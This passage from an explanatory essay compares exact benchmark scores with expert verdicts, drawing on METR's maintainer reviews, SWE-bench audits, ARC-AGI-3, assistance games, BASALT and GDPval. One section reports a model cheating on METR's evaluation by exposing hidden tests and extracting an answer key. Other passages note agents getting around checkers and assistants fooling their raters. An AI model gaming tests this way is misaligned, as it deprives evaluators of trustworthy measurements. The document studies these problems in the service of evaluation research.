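In the correlation studies, the two tests differed in both the work and the scoring, so a low correlation could come from either. Scoring the same work twice, once with a program and once with experts, is a more direct way to find out what exact scoring misses. If the program accepts a piece of work and the experts don't, either their criteria differ or one of the verdicts is a mistake. The difficulty of the task and the ability of the model can't explain the disagreement, because both verdicts are about the same work.

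The main experiments of this kind use software rather than games, so they can show how much of an expert's standard an exact score leaves out, but not whether skill at games carries over to other work. Programmers write unit tests for a particular feature, which makes the tests about as close to the real job as an exact score gets. If even these tests leave out much of what experts want, a chess score presumably leaves out more when someone uses it to choose an adviser for a headteacher, though the experiments didn't test this.

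Open-source projects keep their code in a public repository. Someone who wants to fix a reported problem (an issue) submits a set of changes (a patch). A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, then decides whether to merge the patch into the shared code. This decision is the expert verdict in most of what follows. It depends on whether the code works, but also on whether others can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it comes with documentation.

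### Working code that wasn't ready to merge

METR's *Research Update* describes an early comparison, from August 2025. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, wanted to explain why, surprisingly, experienced developers in its field trial had worked more slowly with AI tools. It took 18 issues from two large projects in that trial. Maintainers had resolved each issue in 20 minutes to four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the human-written tests, and passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

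METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand and judged that none was ready to merge without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, so the same work scored 27% on the tests and 0% in the manual review.

| Problem found in review | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
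| Too few tests of its own | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 7 | 2 |

The tests were fairly good at detecting whether the core of the code worked, which was their purpose. The other problems were nearly as common among passing submissions as among failing ones. One passing submission added a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several symbols stays whole. It did the same job as the human version, but it didn't use an existing function that did part of the work, repeated unnecessary checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes.

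In another task, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. Its version returned the list, whereas the human version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify which was right, no test covered the difference, and the reviewer couldn't tell. Even a small, ordinary programming task can have an unclear criterion because nobody thought to mention one detail.

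Four passing submissions are too few for a precise estimate. If maintainers would accept half of all passing work, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. METR also points out that both projects are mature and unusually strict, that it chose issues with good tests, and that it used a basic agent. A yes-or-no verdict on merging doesn't show how close a submission came. The staff guessed that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole job. An unmergeable patch might still save a developer time.

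### Asking the maintainers

METR dealt with several of these weaknesses in a larger study in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects that AI companies had relied on as a standard measure of coding ability. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its patch works.

Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They worked much as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks and were told to ignore whether a patch included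 its own tests. That instruction favoured the models, because a lack of tests was the only problem shared by all four passing submissions in the earlier study.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, without being told this. They accepted only 68% of them, but on average rated them 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed with the earlier decisions mainly about finishing touches.

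Comparing models with a standard of 100% would therefore be unfair, because even work that a project had accepted didn't reach it. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human rate. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is

0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

The test scores don't change, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let T be the share of patches that passed the tests and M the share that maintainers accepted. Then

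T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and T about 57.6.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches, raw | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| AI patches, adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24 points |
| Human patches, raw | 100% | 68% | 32 points |

Holding the models to the standard that human work met therefore removes nearly a third of the raw gap. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

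### What the division assumes

Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches only if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. They may have recognised some of the human patches as code already in the project and judged them more leniently. The 68% baseline would then be too high, and the models' adjusted scores would be too low.

The division also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If 41 of 100 patches are good, they would accept about 28 good ones and 6 bad ones. The total is 34, as in the example above, but the true share of good patches is 41% instead of 50%. A later section gives the general correction for both kinds of error.

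A deeper problem is that the rejected human patches may not have been good. If a maintainer was tired or missed something, the rejection is an error and the adjustment removes it. But she may have stricter standards than the colleague who merged the patch years ago. In that case the maintainers disagree about what counts as acceptable, and there is no single true rate for the division to recover. The adjusted score still works as a comparison, showing that maintainers accepted AI patches about a third as often as they accepted their colleagues' patches (23% against 68%).

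The baseline is also imprecise, because it is based on 47 patches. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or nearly 7 percentage points, so the long-run human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Over that range, the adjusted gap is about 16 to 30 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted 39% of human patches. The models' scores were also roughly half of their test scores when METR lowered the threshold and counted every patch that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

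### Bugs, style and the trend over time

Maintainers rejected many patches mainly for bad style or ignored conventions, but they rejected others because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the original problem. Tests are meant to catch the last two problems, and more thorough tests could have done so. Better tests would help much less with a patch that works but is hard to read.

The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on it. Neither difference was visible from the test scores alone.

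The mismatch argument predicts that training against tests widens the gap between tests and experts. If so, the maintainers' scores should rise more slowly than the test scores. They rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark when it came out, cuts the difference to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend was reversed. The five models also differ in many ways besides how heavily their developers trained them against tests, so even a clear trend would not have identified the cause.

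METR says it has not found a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no reviewer feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a test score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's issues to its maintainers' satisfaction.

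### Writing the maintainers' standards into the score

The newest model in that study dates from late 2025. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested later models on whether their code is good enough to merge. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and trains its own models for software engineering, so the company has a commercial interest in how buyers compare coding systems.

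More than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks for 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They listed what a patch must do and marked some requirements as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the requirements it meets.

Programs check some of the requirements. For example, the benchmark runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the fault. Another check limits which files a patch may change. A language model grades readability and design. It can also adapt the reference tests to a patch that uses different function names, so that a correct solution doesn't fail because of its naming.

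One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 kept using the new function for the first line of a long warning and then printing the remaining lines directly. This produces the same output today, but if a maintainer later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainers made this a blocker, though a test that compared only the output would pass it.

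Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Since the sets are nested, these figures imply an average of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks, assuming the same settings throughout. The 13.4% covers only tasks that Cognition selected for their difficulty. The pass rate must be at least as high as the score, because a patch that clears every blocker but misses some lesser points passes with a score below 100%.

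In FrontierCode, maintainers wrote the criteria but did not review the models' patches, so it doesn't repeat METR's experiment. To find out whether the longer list of checks closes the gap, maintainers would have to review patches that had cleared all the blockers, without knowing the patches' scores. Lu and colleagues instead had each task's author try to get a bad solution past the grading and a good but unusual one rejected, and then tighten or loosen the criteria. They claim an 81% improvement over an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer errors of every kind.

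Outsiders can't easily check such claims because Cognition does not plan to publish the tasks. The research group Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" in its catalogue of benchmarks. Cognition has since moved to version 2.0, so the June scores are not current.

In another benchmark, SlopCodeBench, agents repeatedly extend their own code, and formulas measure its quality. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the core tests at 53.8% of the stages, up from 44.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. Its code was slightly more verbose (0.965 against 0.932) but had less erosion, a measure of decaying structure (0.442 against 0.490). GPT-5.3 Codex passed many more core tests than GPT-5.2 Codex but did worse on both quality measures. These results suggest that code quality doesn't automatically improve with test scores. But the formulas are proxies too, and a maintainer might not mind some of the verbosity.

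### Tests that fail correct work

The tests discussed so far were too lenient, but tests can also be too strict, as the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair problems from an older set. Two years later, it audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

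In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one issue was a request for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests tried to import a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One human patch had fixed three separate issues. The model received the description of only one but had to pass the tests for all three.

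The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If passing those required inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%, about 3 points above the 80.9% that leading models had already reached.

Some models had information that wasn't in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass a faulty test through memory instead of skill.

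These faults matter for METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR checked this for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch in only one, but it hadn't chosen the issues at random. The audit suggests that the true rate of wrongful rejections may be higher, at least on the problems that models fail most. Correcting for them would narrow the gap, but it would close completely only if maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that failed the tests, the same share as for patches that passed. The test results would then be no help in predicting which patches maintainers accept, which is hard to believe.

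OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited that benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of the 80.3% score must come from broken tasks.

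Some of these tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The auditors didn't fully agree about which were which. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. The engineers found thin tests in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A test program returns the same result for a patch each time, but deciding whether that result is fair took five engineers per task, and they sometimes disagreed. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it benefits if people blame the tests for failures, though retracting its own advice did not make it look good.

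A task that no model passes is just as hard to interpret. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined 125 tasks, mostly done by typing commands, that all scored zero because no agent had passed them honestly. They kept 78 as plausibly hard. In 14 others, even the task author's solution failed, and in 8 the computing environment was the main cause of failure. Agents could pass another 4 only by getting around the checker, and for the remaining 21 there was too little evidence that a solution existed.

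### Deciding whether cheating counts

Even with sound tests, someone has to decide which ways of passing them are legitimate. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

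The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how such attempts are counted.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
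| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

A made-up example shows how the same attempts can give such different answers. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheated tasks are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so it could be shorter than these tasks, equal to them or longer, depending on how cheating is counted. In the real test, leaving out the cheated tasks removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative ones.

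METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used expert judgement to interpret an exactly scored test, concluding from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer notes that the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

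This kind of dispute rarely arises in computer chess, because the program that runs the game blocks illegal moves and a checkmate is always a win. A coding agent works on a general-purpose computer, where it can look for the answer key. Benchmark designers have to forbid such actions one by one or detect them afterwards. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

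Snorkel AI (2026) deals with the problem by removing tasks. Its coding benchmark reports "basic" and "tasteful" solutions separately, and by default its leaderboard leaves out any task on which a top model cheated. This rule removed 12 of 100 tasks from one version. After the company ran more attempts per model, it could discard those that involved cheating and still have enough honest ones to score, so it dropped only 5 tasks.

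## Games whose goal is hidden or judged by people

A coding benchmark at least specifies what the model should fix, even if the tests turn out to check something else. Researchers have also built games in which the player has to discover the goal, games in which only another player knows it, and games in which people judge the result because nobody can write the goal down as a rule. A system can still practise these games repeatedly, but it faces some of the same uncertainty as an adviser to the headteacher.

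### A goal the player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A language model also receives a short prompt, but learns from it only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. When the player meets a level's win condition, the level ends and a harder one begins.

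*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes games designed to keep players from relying on what they already know. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers avoided resemblances to existing video games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

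A program scores each level by comparing the number of actions the player took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores (1/2)² = 25%, and one who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trying moves at random. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the average. (The paper's text gives 115% as the highest level score, but the printed formula allows 1.15², or about 132%.) Later levels carry more weight, and a game's total cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels the player completed.

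Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | did not finish | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | did not reach | 0% | 0 |

One agent finished 60% of the levels but scored only 15%, so a low score can mean that a system never worked out the goal or that it did so slowly.

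When the benchmark opened in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score was achieved with the Standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after the systems could finish the games.

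The very low early scores may partly reflect poor memory rather than an inability to work out a goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the earlier GPT-5.6 performed when it retained its reasoning and condensed its history. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra also show a large effect.

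The launch tests showed that a harness can bring in outside help. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while working on three of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way. Someone who has seen the games can write useful strategies into the harness, so the goal is no longer entirely hidden. The foundation therefore leaves results on the public games off its official leaderboard. It also released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported score of 100% on the public games for a system called Tycho. That score is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's scores on the private games.

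*ARC-AGI-3*'s organisers also run a Kaggle competition on hidden games. Each system must run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 in the competition. It attributes performance on the benchmark to perception, not planning, whereas the foundation had concluded from the Duke results that perception did not limit the leading models. Both conclusions could be true of the systems tested. They differ on construct validity, or what the benchmark measures, and the exact score doesn't resolve that disagreement.

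Unlike chess, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out an unstated goal, as an adviser to the headteacher would have to work out what she wanted. But the game confirms a correct guess by ending the level, and the adviser would get no such signal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### A goal in another player's head

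In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Call the person's goal θ. At each step t, the person takes action a^H and the assistant takes action a^R, and both receive the reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). They try to maximise

E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)],

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The assistant can't see θ, so it has to infer the goal from what the person does.

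An assistant trained to earn good ratings can gain by fooling the person who rates it. An assistance game removes this incentive by basing the reward on the person's goal instead of anyone's opinion of the result. Because the assistant isn't told the goal, it also has a reason to watch or ask when it is unsure. Earlier experiments used only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a game where the assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with cubic blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

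If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being right, placing it has an expected immediate reward of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it should place the block only if p is above one half. Suppose it thinks the walls are equally likely to be three or four blocks high, and it has built a fourth row. The person then breaks one block in that row. If the plan has three rows, suppose the chance of the person doing this is 30%, and if it has four, only 1%, by mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability of three rows is now

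0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

The correction therefore raises the expected reward of removing another fourth-row block from 0 to about 0.94. Similarly, after a person broke one or two wrong blocks, the trained assistant broke the others.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, built essentially none of the house in this game. Its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build little or nothing. Changes to the rewards and training raised the share of the house it built to only 7%.

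Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by separating prediction from action. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero searches ahead using the rules and the win condition. In AssistanceZero, the goal and the person's next action are unknown, so a neural network predicts both for the search to use. In simulation, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. This supports Hassabis's view that algorithms from games can be useful elsewhere.

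Training on this scale requires a simulated person, and a poor simulation could teach the assistant to help in ways that don't suit real people. The team recorded five people over 18 building sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. Two models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly, and had completed 96% or 97% of a house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. The team chose a model that combined imitation of the recordings with search, which had completed 44% in the same time.

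The team then tested the assistant with people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert, in random order so that practice didn't consistently favour one condition. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

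The study didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, because people would find it hard to rate a single action such as a step to the left. It therefore doesn't show that assistance games prevent the deception that ratings can encourage. The participants also had an exact plan, so a program could count the remaining errors. A couple who will recognize a good wedding speech when they hear it have no such plan for an assistant to infer, and the two sisters have different plans. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using written task descriptions as goals and having another model decide whether a conversation achieved them. The reward would then depend on that model's decision, which could be wrong.

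### Tasks that came without a reward

The MineRL BASALT competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, used Minecraft tasks that no program scored for success. BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks. In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) explain that many real tasks have objectives that are hard to specify exactly, and that they wanted to encourage methods that learn these objectives from people.

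The four tasks differ in how much of the criterion a program could plausibly check.

| Task | Time limit | A program could check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave without digging down to one | 3 minutes | Whether the agent dug | Whether the place counts as a cave |
| Make a beautiful waterfall and photograph it | 5 minutes | Whether water is flowing | Whether the waterfall is beautiful and the view scenic |
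| Pen at least two animals of one kind beside a village house | 5 minutes | The animals, the fence and the gate | Whether players can use the pen easily |
| Build a house in the style of the village | 12 minutes | Whether the agent placed blocks | Whether the style and location are suitable |

The "photograph" was simply the agent's view when it pressed the Escape key, which also ended the task.

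In 2022 the organisers supplied more than 600 hours of recorded human play and an OpenAI model that could already move around Minecraft. Teams adapted the model or combined it with other software, and 63 of them made 504 submissions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared videos of two agents and chose the one that had done the task better, or declared a draw. The workers had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify every answer. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 from 65 workers.

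### From comparisons to a rating

The organisers turned the workers' verdicts into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Ralf Herbrich, Tom Minka and Thore Graepel published in 2006. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill by a normal distribution with mean μ, the best estimate, and standard deviation σ, the uncertainty about it. An agent's performance in a single comparison varies around its skill with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. Leaving out draws, if agent i beats agent j, then

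c² = 2β² + σ_i² + σ_j²

t = (μ_i − μ_j)/c

v = φ(t)/Φ(t)

new μ_i = μ_i + (σ_i²/c)v

new μ_j = μ_j − (σ_j²/c)v

new σ_i² = σ_i²[1 − (σ_i²/c²)v(v + t)],

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Φ is the area under it to the left of t. The same last formula, with σ_j in place of σ_i, updates the loser's uncertainty. The factor v is large when the result is a surprise, so an unexpected win changes the ratings more than an expected one.

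Suppose a judge prefers the first of two new agents' waterfalls. With the usual starting values, both agents have μ = 25 and σ = 8.33, and β is 4.17. Then c is 13.18, t is 0, and v is 0.399/0.5 = 0.798. The change in each mean is

(69.4/13.18) × 0.798 ≈ 4.2,

so the winner moves to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2. TrueSkill now gives the first agent a 76% chance of winning their next comparison.

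The full version also uses draws, which it treats as evidence that two agents are about equally good. If the next judge declared a draw between these two agents, and TrueSkill counted only near-identical performances as draws, their ratings would move back to about 26.1 and 23.9.

For each task, the organisers subtracted the average rating from every agent's rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of the ratings, or by 1 if the standard deviation was less than 1. The table shows some of the results, including those of two expert human players and an agent that acted at random.

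| Entrant | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
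| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both experts beat every agent at every task by a wide margin. These agents date from 2022, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

TrueSkill ratings can also hide disagreement between judges. In an ordinary game, β represents luck and variations in form, but here it also covers differences in taste. Suppose 60% of judges always prefer one agent's houses because they match the village, and 40% always prefer another's because they have larger windows. TrueSkill models this as a slightly better agent with variable performance. More votes reduce σ and make the first agent's lead look more certain, even though 40% of judges would still choose the other agent every time.

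### Why there were fewer draws

In 2021, judges called about 80% of the comparisons between agents a draw. In 2022, they called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave task, 31% for the waterfall, and 44% for both the animal pen and the house. The 2022 judges gave 3,049 answers and picked a better agent in 1,914 of them. At the 2021 draw rate, they would have picked one in only about 610.

The agents had improved, but the judges had also changed from a small group of contractors in 2021 to Mechanical Turk workers in 2022, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that this switch may explain the fall. The new judges also had to justify their choices, which may have made them look harder for a difference between agents. Removing 417 poor answers can't explain most of the fall, because even if all of them had been draws, putting them back would raise the 2022 draw rate only from 37% to 45%.

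The frequency of draws isn't a good measure of how unclear a task's criterion is. Of the four tasks, the animal pen had the most precise instructions but the highest rate of draws, while finding a cave had the lowest rate. The organisers concluded that the agents' attempts at pens and houses were harder to tell apart. One likely reason is that many attempts failed, since two agents that wander around a village without catching an animal would draw under almost any criterion.

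### High scores by unintended methods

The team GoUp won the competition partly with hand-written scripts, which were fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. It also trained image detectors to recognise caves, animals and flat ground. The scripts were within the rules and probably a sensible way to build a house, but they contribute little to learning from human feedback, which the organisers set up the competition to encourage.

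KAIROS followed this aim more closely. It had people compare videos of its agent during training, learned a reward from their preferences, and combined this with imitation of the recorded players. Its average score was slightly below the baseline's.

Milani and colleagues write that competitions of this kind usually offer some way to place high "without meaningfully following the intent." They considered strict rules on methods, but such rules take work to check, and the line between allowed and forbidden methods is hard to draw, so they allowed any method and had advisers award separate research prizes. KAIROS won one of these despite its low score. UniTeam, which copied actions from similar moments in the recordings, won second place as well as research prizes.

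The judges scored how well an agent did the task, as the organisers had asked. But the organisers wanted better learning methods, and even a careful human judgment of a house was only a proxy for progress on those.

### What human judgement costs

Later Minecraft projects have tried to make open-ended judging easier to scale. In MC-Bench, created by high-school student Adi Singh, two language models build the same thing, such as a pineapple or a scene of the fall of the Berlin Wall. Visitors to the website choose the build they prefer before learning which model made it. The German technology magazine t3n reported in *Minecraft-Blöcke statt stumpfe Zahlen* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in early 2025 with a win rate of 85%, ahead of GPT-4.5 with about 73%.

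Claude had taken part in 736 comparisons. If they were independent, the standard error of its win rate was about 1.3 percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the lead. But MC-Bench voters chose what they liked, so an appealing pineapple with the wrong leaves could win. BASALT's judges had to decide which agent had better completed a written task.

Another approach is to automate the judging. *MCU* (2023), a framework for testing Minecraft agents on a wide range of tasks, reports 91.5% alignment between its evaluations and human ratings. People or software must also check that the tasks are reasonable. *MCU* filters out tasks that the game's rules make impossible, such as mining a diamond with a wooden pickaxe. It also criticises an older benchmark for asking agents to design and build a city's transport system, which would be extremely hard even for a person.

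People take longer to judge a result than a program takes to check a win condition. If each of BASALT's 3,049 answers from human judges took five minutes, including watching the videos, the judging would have taken about 254 hours. At that rate, the million judgments needed to train a system on that many verdicts would take more than 83,000 hours. For ARC-AGI-3 and Game Arena, the expense is in running the models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000.

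Each agent's score also depends on the other entrants. If three agents have TrueSkill ratings of 20, 25 and 30, the organisers' adjustment gives them scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If a much stronger agent with a rating of 45 joins and the other ratings stay the same, the scores become −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The agent rated 30 drops from 1.22 to 0, although its houses are no worse. To compare agents from different years, organisers would have to keep some old entrants in the competition and have the same kind of judges compare them with the new ones.

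## Professional work graded by experts and rubrics

Crowd workers who had passed a short quiz could compare two waterfalls in the Minecraft competition, but judging a legal memo or a bathroom design takes someone who knows the trade, and such experts often disagree. OpenAI asks practitioners which of two pieces of work they prefer. The Remote Labor Index grades work by whether a reasonable client would accept it. For HealthBench, doctors wrote in advance what a good answer should contain.

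### Practitioners choose between unlabelled pieces

OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval around the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Each task consists of a request, often some reference files, and a professional's finished work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe one in which a supervisor at a private investigation firm must combine two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim into a single report.

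OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 public tasks three times. Three experts in the relevant occupation graded each attempt. Each expert received the request, the reference files, and the model's and the human's work, without being told which was which, then chose the better piece or declared a tie and explained the choice in writing. This made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took at least about 2,000 hours of expert time.

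A verdict counts as H = 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if she prefers the human's. The agreement between two graders is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a grader who prefers the model and a grader who sees a tie agree by 0.5. Experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. It did worse on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own output.

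The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham. Losing work can vary widely in quality. When OpenAI asked other experts to review work by GPT-5 that had lost, they judged the model's version better than the human's in about 23% of ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and usable but weaker than the human's in the remaining half or so.

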